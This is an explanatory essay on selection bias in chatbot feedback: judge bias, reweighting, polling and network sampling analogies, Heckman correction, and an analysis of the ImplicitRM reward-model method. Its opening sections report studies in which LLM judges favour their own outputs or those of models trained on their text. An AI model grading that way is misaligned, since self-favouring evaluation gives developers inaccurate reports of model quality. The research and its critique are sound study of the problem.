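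AI judges can favour their own output even when the criteria are clear. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave judges criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passed a particular test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. These errors were rare, since it judged 97% of the tests correctly overall, and the ratio dropped to between 7 and 15 in most comparisons at similar difficulty. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than a panel of judges did, after allowing for its general leniency. But two Llama models were less lenient towards their own medical answers than towards other models'.

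### Judges that favour their students

Developers also train new models on text written by older ones. If an older model then acts as judge, it may be scoring its own "student", a model trained on its text. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much judges favor their own students. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a small model was trained on each set of answers. All three older models then judged the copies against each other. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two teachers' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, the average is 50% and the excess is 20% of that average.

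The score was 23.6% for students of GPT-4o and Gemini, but about zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect depends a lot on the pair. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it faded as the link between teacher and judge grew weaker:

| Link between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

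The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers, but a simple classifier could tell the students apart 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits roughly halved the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini, so similar style probably explains a good part of this leakage. Shared mistakes seem more important for Goel's judges, which were marking answers right or wrong.

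### Ranking models and training them

These biases do the most direct damage to rankings. Awuni and colleagues note that among the ten leading models on one popular leaderboard, the typical gap between neighbours was about one point, much less than the 6.7 points of family favouritism. (The two scales differ, so the comparison is only rough.)

Training is different because the two answers in a comparison usually come from the same model. Any bias the judge has towards its own model family then helps both answers equally and cancels out. But a preference for whichever answer is more like the judge's own does not cancel out. If the judge keeps choosing that answer, training will gradually make the model more like the judge, including in its mistakes.

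In a setting close to this one, Li and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train students on the older models' verdicts between pairs of answers. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students that imitated the older models' answers. Verdicts transmit much less of a judge's style than examples do. That is reassuring for a single round of training, but a developer who optimises against the same judge for longer could get a larger effect. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make such training degrade sooner, though they haven't tested this.

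Adding more judges helps less than one would hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates how many independent judges a panel is worth. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

For the paper's nine judges, φ was 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Choosing judges from different companies may not solve this for long. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when different developers built them.

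### When a similar judge is useful

A developer who wants a small, cheap model to write like a larger one has good reason to let the larger one judge it, because resemblance is the goal. Agreement with the designers is likewise the goal when raters are only meant to apply the designers' judgement to more answers. But the larger model's ratings can't also serve as evidence that the small model's answers are good. Resemblance is also harmless when both models have learned the right answer, since the judge is correct to accept it.

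Difference is more useful than similarity for teaching a model something new. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models improved by 7.4 percentage points on average and ended up more accurate than their teachers. They gained most where the two models had initially made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between teacher and student, so much of the apparent benefit of a different teacher came from having a more accurate one.

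## Correcting the sample by weighting, and where weighting fails

A company can sometimes correct skewed feedback by weighting it instead of collecting it again. Pollsters, who rarely get a representative sample, give more weight to people from under-represented groups. A developer can do the same with raters' verdicts after deciding whom the raters should represent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes this explicit by treating raters' choices as samples from a target population, whose preferences the reward model should reproduce.

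### Weighting by group and by propensity

The simplest correction gives every verdict from a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the data

This is one divided by the group's representation, as defined earlier for raters. Suppose half of a company's users are young and half are old, and that 70% of the young and 40% of the old prefer answer A to answer B. Overall, 55% of users prefer A. If 80% of the verdicts come from young users, the raw figure for A is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40, or 64%. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for young users and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for old ones, and the weighted figure is

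0.8 × 0.625 × 70% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 40% = 35% + 20% = 55%

The correction works here because, within each age group, the people who voted have the same tastes as those who didn't. Suppose instead that in both age groups, people who prefer A are twice as likely to vote as people who prefer B. A's share of the votes is then 1.4/1.7, or 82%, among young users and 0.8/1.4, or 57%, among old ones. If young users still cast 80% of the votes, the raw figure is 77%. Weighting by age brings it down to about 70%, midway between 82% and 57%, which is still 15 points too high because B's supporters remain underrepresented within each age group.

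Inverse propensity weighting can in principle correct for both. It weights each verdict by one divided by its propensity p, the probability that it would enter the data:

estimate = Σ (y / p) / Σ (1 / p)

Here y is 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B. Weighting by group is the special case in which everyone in a group has the same propensity. With the right propensity for every vote, the formula gives 55% in this example too. But the company would have to know that supporters of A vote twice as often, and it can't learn this by counting votes.

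### Groups that are missing or nearly missing

Both kinds of weighting require everyone in the target population to have some chance of appearing in the data, a condition statisticians call overlap. If no old users vote, their weight is 0.5/0, which is undefined. The company then knows only that 70% of young users prefer A, so the share of all users who prefer A could be anywhere from 35% (if no old users do) to 85% (if they all do).

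If a group is present but very small, the estimate is possible but noisy, because a few people determine much of the result. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted verdicts that a weighted sample is worth is

effective number = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If 200 of 1,000 verdicts come from old users, the weighted sample is as precise as an unweighted sample of 640. If only 20 come from old users, each of those gets a weight of 25, and the weighted sample is as precise as an unweighted sample of 78. Weighting the 19 surveyed InstructGPT raters by education to match American adults would give 39% of the total weight to the two who had stopped at high school.

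### What selection does to the scores

A developer can put the weights directly into the penalty that trains a Bradley-Terry reward model:

weighted penalty = −Σ w × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes a weighted penalty of this form, but its weights reflect how valid each response seems, based on checks such as whether the rater is consistent. Weighting by population share would need no new machinery, only different weights. (The two sets could conflict, if raters from a scarce group were also less consistent.)

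The table shows what the model would learn from enough votes by young and old users. The gap is r(A) − r(B), the logarithm of the odds for A.

| Selection | Raw share for A | Raw gap | Share after weighting by age | Gap after weighting by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 0.20 |
| Young users cast 80% of votes | 64% | 0.58 | 55% | 0.20 |
| Supporters of A vote twice as often | 71% | 0.89 | 70% | 0.84 |
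| Both | 77% | 1.23 | 70% | 0.84 |

Selection on people can do only limited damage, because the overall gap always stays between the gaps for old users (−0.41) and young users (0.85). If the two groups agreed, a skewed mix would do no harm. Selection on verdicts isn't confined to that range, because it adds log 2, or 0.69, to the gap within each group, whether or not the groups agree. For old users, it moves the gap from −0.41 to 0.29, so a group that prefers B seems to prefer A.

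A leads in every row, but the size of the gap matters once the developer trains the chatbot on the scores. Full optimisation multiplies the starting odds of producing A rather than B by e^(gap/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the chatbot's starting behaviour. With τ at 0.1, the true gap of 0.20 multiplies those odds by about 7, while the gap of 0.58 multiplies them by more than 300.

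The effect of selecting prompts depends on how well the reward model distinguishes between them. Suppose users prefer the longer of two answers 80% of the time when they ask for instructions, but 30% of the time when they want a quick fact. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of question can learn both preferences from any mix of prompts, though it learns the second less precisely if there are few factual prompts. A model that gives length the same score everywhere learns a single preference that depends on the mix. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, it scores the longer answer 0.20 higher. If 90% of the prompts ask for instructions, it scores the longer answer 1.10 higher. If real use is evenly split, weighting the prompts to match it would bring the difference back to 0.20. That is the right average, but it is still wrong for factual questions, where the longer answer should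 score 0.85 lower. Weighting also can't help with subjects that no prompt covered.

### A test with simulated annotators

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested group weighting on classifiers that learn from people's judgements to detect offensive tweets. These were not reward models, and the annotators were partly simulated. The researchers started with 12 real yes-or-no judgements for each of 3,000 tweets. From these they derived two equally common types of person, one less likely than the real annotators to find a tweet offensive and one more likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points.

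The balanced training data had six judgements per tweet from each type. A skewed version kept only three from the more sensitive type, which supplied a third of the data. The weights are 0.5/(2/3) = 0.75 for the less sensitive type and 0.5/(1/3) = 1.5 for the more sensitive one. Because only their ratio matters, the researchers could rescale the weights to 1 and 2 and include every judgement from the more sensitive type twice.

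Models trained on the skewed data gave worse estimates of how many people would find a tweet offensive, and the error grew as the two types moved apart. Duplicating the scarce judgements brought the error back to about the level achieved with balanced data. But the models were about equally good at classifying tweets as offensive or not, whichever data they learned from. A yes-or-no answer depends only on which side of 50% an estimate falls, and in the example with young and old users, 64% and 55% both favour A. A developer who tests a reward model only by how often it picks the preferred answer could easily miss this kind of skew.

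For hate speech, which was rarer, duplication brought no clear improvement, and over part of the range the models trained on balanced data had the largest errors. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label and the design of their simulation. In particular, the standard of comparison may be the cause.

They compared each model's estimates with the original annotators' answers. If none of those annotators called a tweet hateful, the less sensitive type's rate can't go below zero, while the more sensitive type might call it hateful 20% of the time. The true share in the simulated population is then 10%, but the original annotators' share is still zero, so a model that learned the right share would look wrong. This can't happen with tweets that split the annotators nearly evenly, and there duplication helped with both offensive language and hate speech.

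In the simulation, only a person's type skewed the data. A real company would have to find out which traits affect both people's willingness to rate and their verdicts, get honest answers about those traits from its raters, and find figures for the same traits in the target population. Eckman and colleagues note that annotators sometimes give inaccurate information about themselves. Ali and colleagues found disagreement within demographic groups, which suggests that demographic traits may also explain too little of the variation in verdicts.

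### Election polls on a games console

Weighting can correct a very skewed sample if pollsters know enough about the people in it. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues analysed a poll that 345,858 people answered on Microsoft's Xbox console during the 2012 US presidential campaign. Men made up 93% of respondents but 47% of voters, and people under 30 made up 65% of respondents but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

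The researchers divided voters into cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. They then estimated Obama's support in each cell and averaged the cells according to their size in the electorate:

estimate = Σ (N × ŷ) / Σ N

Here N is the number of voters in a cell and ŷ is the estimated support there. The 176,256 cells had only about two respondents each on average, and many must have been empty. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that estimates each cell partly from similar ones, so that its figure for older women in Ohio also draws on older women elsewhere and on other Ohioans. Their estimate on the day before the election was 0.6 percentage points from the result. Even their estimate for women aged 65 and over was within a percentage point of the exit poll. The large sample helped, since the 7% of respondents who were women still numbered about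 24,000.

The choice of traits mattered a great deal. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) used the same panel to study the first presidential debate, in which most commentators thought Obama had done badly. Polls in the news then showed a sharp swing to Romney, and so did the Xbox data when the researchers weighted them by sex, race, age, education and state. But much of this swing came from Democrats who had stopped answering. Among white male graduates aged 30 to 44 in California, for example, Republicans made up a larger share of respondents after the debate than before it. When the researchers also weighted by party, ideology and past vote, most of the swing disappeared.

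These Democrats were missing because of their mood, not their age or education, so demographic weights couldn't correct for their absence. Weighting on the additional traits could, because respondents had reported those traits when they joined the panel, before the debate could affect their answers. A chatbot company could similarly ask new users whether they like long answers, and weight later votes by their replies. This would help if people's general tastes determine who votes, but it would do little about a user who votes only because one answer was infuriating.

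To weight in this way, pollsters also need to know how common each combination of traits is among voters, which Wang and colleagues took from a 2008 exit poll of 101,638 people. Companies have an advantage if the target population is their own users, because their logs can show how many people use each device, live in each country or ask about each subject, including people who never give feedback. They usually don't record users' politics or education, so they would need a separate survey for those.

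### Samples recruited through friends

Health researchers often study groups that have no membership list, such as people who inject drugs. In respondent-driven sampling, they interview a few members and give them coupons to pass on to acquaintances in the group. Those acquaintances come for an interview and receive coupons in turn. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced the method in a 1997 article, which Columbia Public Health's *Respondent-Driven Sampling* lists as seminal.

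People with many acquaintances are more likely to receive a coupon. Volz and Heckathorn, in *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling*, show that if a chain of coupons moves at random along mutual ties, it eventually reaches each person with a probability proportional to d, their number of contacts. The correction is to weight by the inverse:

estimate = Σ (y / d) / Σ (1 / d)

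In the earlier example of the friendship paradox, half of a population had 2 friends each and half had 10. Overall, 40% of the population drank heavily, but 53% of people's friends did. Of 120 people recruited through friends, about 100 would have 10 friends and 20 would have 2. Weighting each person by one divided by their number of friends gives both groups a total weight of 10, so the estimate returns to 40%.

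This depends on participants reporting their number of contacts accurately and passing coupons to contacts at random. Goel and Salganik (2009) say in *Respondent-driven sampling as Markov chain Monte Carlo* that random recruitment almost certainly doesn't happen in most studies. In Chicago, some drug users were more likely to recruit people they were close to. Overlap matters here too, because coupons can't reach anyone who has no connection to the rest of the network.

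Even when all the assumptions hold, homophily makes the estimates noisy. If recruits tend to resemble their recruiters, each new one adds less information. Goel and Salganik analyse two equally large groups with infection rates a and b and an overall rate of m. In a long chain where each person recruits one other, the variance exceeds that of a random sample of the same size by a factor of about

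1 + (a − b)² × λ / (2 × (1 − λ) × m × (1 − m))

Here λ is the spectral homophily, which determines how quickly groups reach agreement in Golub and Jackson's model. If 90% of recruitment stays within a group, λ is 0.8. With infection rates of 30% and 10%, the factor is 1.5, so 500 recruits give an estimate about as precise as 335 randomly chosen people would. If each participant can recruit up to three others, as is usual, that number falls to 136, because more of the recruits come from the same few branches.

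Weighting can perform worse on real networks. *Assessing respondent-driven sampling* (Goel and Salganik, 2010) simulated the method on 85 networks that other researchers had mapped. One covered 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, including sex workers and drug users, and the rest were in American schools. The simulations met the method's theoretical assumptions, and the weighted estimates had almost no bias. But in Colorado Springs, the median variance was 11 times that of a random sample of the same size, so 500 recruits gave about as much precision as 45 randomly sampled people, and the 95% confidence intervals typically contained the true value 52% of the time. In the schools, the corresponding figures were 5.9 times, 85 people and 62%.

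The weights also made little difference to most estimates, because most traits were only weakly related to how many contacts a person had. In Colorado Springs, being a drug dealer, a sex worker or unemployed was related to the number of contacts, and the weights improved those three estimates considerably. *Bias-Variance and Breadth-Depth Tradeoffs in Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2012) finds weighting by estimated contacts questionable in many circumstances and explores milder weights as a compromise.

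Researchers can't always tell how noisy their estimates are. *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* (2013) compares two networks. Estimates from 5,000 recruits were as precise as estimates from about 2,500 randomly chosen people in one network and about 170 in the other. The standard method of estimating variance produced the same result for both.

A company that finds raters through referrals could use these weights if it asked each rater how many other potential raters they know. The weights are probably more useful for votes in a live product, where heavy users are over-represented much as popular people are among friends. The company knows exactly how many votes each user has cast, so it can divide each vote by that number to give every voter the same total weight. This makes sense if the company wants to measure the average user rather than the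 average conversation. Either way, the data still leaves out users who never vote.

### Where the propensities come from

In the earlier film example, a viewer rates half of the films they love and one in twenty of those they hate. Inverse propensity weighting counts each of the 50 five-star ratings twice and each of the 5 one-star ratings 20 times. That makes 100 of each, and the average falls from 4.6 to the correct 3.

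Schnabel and colleagues distinguish between data selected by a system and data selected by its users. If a company chooses at random which prompts to send to paid raters, and the raters judge everything they receive, the company can set and record each prompt's propensity (its probability of entering the data) and weight the prompts exactly. When users decide whether to react, the company has to estimate the propensities.

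Rough estimates can still be useful. Suppose the analyst thinks the viewer rates one in ten of the films they hate, double the true rate. The one-star ratings then count as 50 films instead of 100, and the average is 3.67, much closer to the true average of 3 than the unweighted 4.6. In simulations by Schnabel and colleagues, weighting with estimated propensities never did worse than not weighting, even when the estimates were poor. Their analysis also suggests that overestimating very small propensities can help, because it prevents a few ratings from dominating the result.

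They tried two ways of estimating propensities on real data. The first lets the propensity depend on the rating itself:

P(rated | r stars) = P(r stars | rated) × P(rated) / P(r stars)

An analyst can estimate everything on the right side of the equation from the ordinary data except P(r stars), the share of all items that would get r stars, including those nobody rated. To estimate that share, the researchers used Yahoo song ratings in which 5,400 users had also rated ten randomly chosen songs each. They set aside 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the propensities. A prediction model trained with the resulting weights had a mean squared error of 0.99 on the remaining random ratings, compared with 1.89 for the same kind of model trained without weights.

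The second way is to predict who rates what from observed traits, which needs no random sample. The researchers asked 290 online workers to shop for a coat in a simulated web shop, then to rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. They estimated the propensities from traits such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour. Weighting reduced the error from 1.20 to 1.09, a much smaller improvement than with the songs. The datasets differ too much to show which method is better. However, the second method assumes that people with the same observed traits are equally likely to rate an item whether they like it or not.

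That assumption fails for the supporters of A who vote twice as often as other people of the same age. A developer could use the first method if a random sample of users had given their verdicts. Otherwise the developer has to model how a user's verdict affects the chance that they react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for signals such as copying an answer.

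## Estimating the feedback that was never given

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers to 1,000 users and gets 30 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. If users' verdicts can affect whether they vote, very different situations fit these counts exactly:

| Satisfied users | Share of satisfied users who vote | Share of dissatisfied users who vote | Ratio of the two rates (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 9% | 9% | 1 |
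| 50% | 6% | 12% | 2 |
| 80% | 3.75% | 30% | 8 |

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe this as two equations with three unknowns. The unknowns are the satisfied share q and the two groups' response rates, and the equations are the two counts. Dividing one equation by the other gives

q / (1 − q) = κ × (thumbs-up / thumbs-down)

Here κ is the probability that a dissatisfied user votes divided by the probability that a satisfied user does. An analyst can't learn κ by collecting more votes, so they have to get it, or something equivalent, from another source.

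### Heckman's selection model

Economists have the same problem with wages, which they can observe only for people who have jobs. Women who could earn little may decide not to work, so the wages of working women are a poor guide to what all women could earn. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, Heckman (1979) proposed a simple correction and applied it to women's labour supply. *Endogenous Sample Selection*, a textbook chapter, lists epidemiology, marketing and finance among the fields that have since used the approach.

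The model has one equation for the opinion and another for the decision to respond. For chatbot ratings from 1 to 10, they would be

rating = β·x + u

the user responds if γ·z + v > 0

Here x stands for everything the analyst knows that affects the opinion, z for everything known that affects responding, and u and v for the unknown influences on each. The model assumes that u and v follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ. If annoyed users are keener to respond, ρ is negative. The average rating among people who respond is then

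β·x + ρσ × λ

where σ is the standard deviation of u, and λ depends only on the probability of responding. It is 1.75 when 10% of people respond, 0.80 when half do, and close to zero when almost everyone does. The analyst first estimates each person's probability of responding, which requires data on the silent users too, and calculates λ from it. The second step is an ordinary regression of the ratings on x and λ. Leaving λ out is the "specification error" of Heckman's title, since it amounts to omitting a variable that matters.

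Suppose a company shows a small rating button to some users and a large one to others, at random. With the small button, 10% respond and give an average rating of 5.25. With the large one, 50% respond and the average is 6.20. The analyst now has two equations:

5.25 = true average + 1.75 × ρσ

6.20 = true average + 0.80 × ρσ

The solution is a ρσ of −1 and a true average of 7. With only one button, there would be one equation, and a true average of 5.25 with no selection would fit it equally well.

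This is why the model needs a variable in z that isn't in x, one that affects whether people respond but not what they think. Without one, λ can vary only with things that also affect opinions, such as the subject of the conversation. The analyst then has to separate the two effects using the exact curve that λ follows, and that curve is correct only if the bell-curve assumption holds.

In a chat product, the prominence of the rating button is probably the best candidate for a variable that affects whether users give a rating but not which rating they would give, provided that the company varies it at random. The company could also randomise direct requests for ratings. A fault that hid the button from a random set of users would work too. Device type wouldn't work, because phone users may be harder to please, and neither would subscription length, because people who dislike the product cancel.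 Even a randomised pop-up could fail if it annoyed people enough to lower their ratings.

The variable also has to change the response rate a lot. At Meta's rate of about one heart per thousand messages, λ is 3.37, and doubling the rate only lowers it to 3.17. The analyst would have to extrapolate about 16 times the gap between those two values, so an error of 0.1 in the difference between the two average ratings would become an error of about 1.6 in the final estimate. The bell-curve assumption matters even in the easier example. Without it, the half of the large-button group that didn't respond could have any average from 1 to 10, and the true average could be anywhere from 3.6 to 8.1.

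### Assuming a range for the missing ratio

Another option is to assume a plausible range for κ. Morandi and Viswanathan tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored chatbot answers from 1 to 10. They counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory, which made the true share of satisfactory answers 62.5%. They sorted the prompts into 18 topics, discarded those that fitted none, then hid the scores and simulated votes on the remaining 10,232 answers. Depending on the topic, satisfied users voted 2% to 12% of the time, and dissatisfied users were 1 to 10 times as likely to vote.

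| Method | Estimated satisfactory share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share of thumbs-up | 26% | – |
| Weighting by topic | 38% | – |
| Model with vague assumptions about response rates | 30% | 14–53% |
| Same model with informed assumptions | 55% | 38–72% |

The informed assumptions were that satisfied users vote about 7% of the time and that κ is about 2.5, with a fairly wide margin around each. In 50 repeated simulations, the model's interval always contained the true share, but its central estimate was too low in 45 of them.

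These assumptions suited the simulation well, since 7% is the midpoint of the range from 2% to 12%. In a version where they were wrong, because satisfied and dissatisfied users voted at the same rate, the informed model was off by 12.5 points and the raw share by only 2.5.

Once the votes are in, an assumption about κ is nearly an assumption about the quality of the answers, although Morandi and Viswanathan stress that they made assumptions only about how people use the buttons. With 26% of votes positive, their central range for κ of 1.4 to 4.6 gives a satisfied share between about 33% and 62% under the formula above. They also suggest that a company could use the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up on its own dashboard as the central value of κ, but the formula then always gives a satisfied share of exactly 50%. They argue that the procedure isn't circular because the range around the central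 value is wide. The wide range helps, but the starting guess is still that half of users are satisfied.

The method seems more useful for tracking changes. If a company sets the range once and keeps it fixed, as they recommend, a later rise in the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down will count as an improvement. As with any ranking based on reactions, this works only while κ stays the same.

Checking how well models fit the votes doesn't help much in choosing between them. A simpler model that ignored the link between verdicts and voting missed the true share by 26 points, yet predicted the votes almost as well as the informed model. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore advise testing such methods on data where the true answers are known.

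### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation uses two models, one that predicts each person's verdict and one that predicts their propensity to respond. It gives the right answer in a large sample if either model is right:

estimate = average over everyone of [m + (R/p) × (y − m)]

Here m is the predicted verdict, p is the estimated propensity to respond, y is the actual verdict, and R is 1 for people who responded and 0 otherwise. For people who didn't respond, the estimate uses only the prediction. It then corrects the average using the prediction errors for people who did, each weighted by 1/p. If the predictions are right, these errors average out to zero, so errors in p don't bias the estimate. If the propensities are right, the weighted errors cancel any bias in the predictions.

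In the earlier example, 70% of young users and 40% of old users prefer answer A, and the true overall share is 55%. Suppose that 8% of the young and 2% of the old vote:

| Predicted support for A | Assumed propensity | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for everyone (wrong) | 8% and 2% (right) | 55% |
| 70% and 40% (right) | 5% for everyone (wrong) | 55% |
| 60% for everyone (wrong) | 5% for everyone (wrong) | 64% |

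When people's decision to vote depends on their verdict, both models tend to be wrong at the same time. If supporters of A vote twice as often as other people of the same age, a model trained on the votes will overestimate support for A in both age groups. A propensity based on age is also wrong, because it ignores the difference in voting rates between A's supporters and everyone else. The predictions match the votes, so there are no errors to correct, and the estimate is 70%, the same as with simple weighting by age.

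*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to a different selection problem. Raters usually compare answers from an existing model, called the reference policy, but the developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new model's answers. The developer can train a preference model to predict the outcome of each comparison, or reweight the recorded choices. If the new model gives an answer 30% of the time and the reference policy gave it 10% of the time, choices about that answer get a weight of three.

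Xu and colleagues start from the predictions and use the weighted errors on recorded choices to correct them. The result approaches the true win rate as the data grow if either the preference model or the estimate of the reference policy is right. They then train the new model to maximise the estimated win rate, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the reference policy. Their method doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model, which fails when, for example, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

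A developer that generated the answers with its own model can know the reference policy exactly, so one of the two conditions is easy to meet. That condition is harder to meet when the answers came from several outside models. Overlap still matters, because no weight can correct for an answer that the reference policy never gives. The method also assumes a recorded verdict for every pair of answers, so it corrects for which answers raters saw but not for users who gave no verdict.

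### How ImplicitRM works

ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues developed for implicit feedback, tries to estimate preferences and propensities at the same time. Their running example is copying. A user who copies an answer presumably liked it, but a user who doesn't may have disliked it or may simply have had no reason to copy it. People often copy factual answers into a document, for instance, but seldom copy a friendly chat. The method assumes that

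copied = liked × acted

where each term is 1 or 0. "Acted" means that the user was disposed to copy the answer if they liked it. This gives four groups, and only the first produces a visible signal:

| Group | Liked | Acted | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

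Two small neural networks work from the same input, which is a numerical summary of the prompt and answer produced by a language model that doesn't change during training. One estimates the probability y that the user liked the answer, and the other estimates the probability t that the user acted. A copied answer certainly belongs to the first group. For an uncopied answer, the probabilities of the other three groups are

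negative and active: (1 − y) × t / (1 − yt)

positive and passive: y × (1 − t) / (1 − yt)

negative and passive: (1 − y) × (1 − t) / (1 − yt)

(The actual formulas also add a tiny constant for numerical stability.) If y is 0.6 and t is 0.5, these come to 29%, 43% and 29%. The method treats the uncopied answer as 43% liked and 57% disliked, while the naive approach would count it as fully disliked.

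These percentages become the labels for training. Let a be the total probability of the two groups in which the user liked the answer, and b the total for the two in which the user acted. The two losses, averaged over all answers, are

preference loss = −[a × log y + (1 − a) × log(1 − y)]

propensity loss = −[b × log t + (1 − b) × log(1 − t)]

In each round of training, the program computes y and t for a batch of answers, calculates the group probabilities, and holds these fixed while it adjusts both networks to reduce their losses. It then repeats this with the new estimates. Once training ends, the preference network becomes the reward model, and the propensity network is no longer needed.

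### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets in which every answer is already rated. HelpSteer has helpfulness scores from 0 to 4, UltraFeedback has GPT-4's overall scores, and PKU-SafeRLHF has harmfulness ratings. They split each set of scores at the median into liked and disliked, simulated which liked answers users would copy, and hid everything else from the models. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the true labels and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

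| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (uncopied means disliked) | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best competing method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Plain weighting did worse than the naive method on HelpSteer, and the basic doubly robust method did worse than it on two of the three datasets. Both still treated uncopied answers as disliked, and reweighting can't correct those labels when they are wrong. ImplicitRM's lead over the best competing method was between 0.03 and 0.05, much smaller than its lead over the naive method.

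The researchers also used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two chatbots, then had another AI model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge whether the chatbots answered harmful requests safely. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score on the HarmBench benchmark was 0.838 after training with the naive reward model, 0.906 with the best competing one and 0.926 with ImplicitRM. On WildGuardMix, another benchmark, the scores were 0.765, 0.841 and 0.883. The reward models ranked in the same order with the second chatbot. These results are encouraging, but training lasted only 20 steps, and Wang and colleagues don't give margins of error for the scores.

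They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. One version ruled out the "positive and passive" group, and another froze the propensity network. The two versions scored 0.685 and 0.646 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which score belongs to which version.

The first of these results is odd whichever score is correct. If no uncopied answer can be liked, then a is 1 for copied answers and 0 for all others, and the preference loss becomes the same as the naive method's loss. This version should therefore have scored about 0.554. Since it scored at least 0.646, the two must have differed in something other than the loss, such as when training stopped. The same difference may account for part of the full method's lead.

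### Whether the estimate is unbiased

Wang and colleagues prove that their preference loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss they would get from the true preferences. The proof is correct but assumes the group probabilities are correct. The probability that a user liked an uncopied answer is y(1 − t)/(1 − yt), so calculating it correctly requires the true y, which is what the method is supposed to find.

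Training might still lead to the true values from a wrong starting point, but the losses give it no reason to. Suppose that users copy a certain kind of answer 30% of the time, and the networks currently put y at 0.6 and t at 0.5. The copied 30% count as fully liked and the other 70% as 43% liked, so the average label is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.43, or 0.6. The preference network already predicts 0.6, so it doesn't change. If y were 0.5 and t were 0.6, the average label would be 0.5, and again nothing would change. In general, if the copying rate equals y × t, the average label is

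yt + (1 − yt) × y(1 − t)/(1 − yt) = yt + y − yt = y

The same holds for t. Any pair of values with the right product is therefore stable, including a pair where t is 1, which is the naive method. The data determine how often users copy an answer, but not how much of that copying comes from liking rather than habit.

Nothing else in the design clearly separates the two networks. They have the same structure and input, and swapping them leaves the total loss unchanged. Which one ends up measuring preference depends on how they start and when training stops. If both start near 0.5 and receive mirror-image updates, both will tend towards the square root of the copying rate.

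That could raise R² even if the method hasn't learned why users stay silent. Suppose that half the answers in an idealised dataset are liked, the text makes it obvious which ones, and users copy half of the liked ones. The naive method scores liked answers at 0.5 and disliked ones at 0, which gives an R² of 0.5. Taking square roots raises the 0.5 score to 0.71 and R² to 0.83. If users copied only one liked answer in ten, the same step would raise R² by 0.68. At that copying rate, Wang and colleagues report an R² gap of about 0.65 between ImplicitRM and the naive method on UltraFeedback. Real preferences are harder to predict from the text, so the match may be partly luck. Taking square roots also doesn't explain the safer chatbots, because it doesn't change which of two answers scores higher.

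The simulation also left out the problem that motivated the method, because it did not give factual answers and friendly chats different copying rates. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers hid liked answers at random until the desired share remained visible, so every liked answer had the same chance of being copied. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) defines this easy case as one where the propensity is constant. The researchers did give disliked answers a lower chance of action, but this has no effect on the data because nobody copies an answer they dislike.

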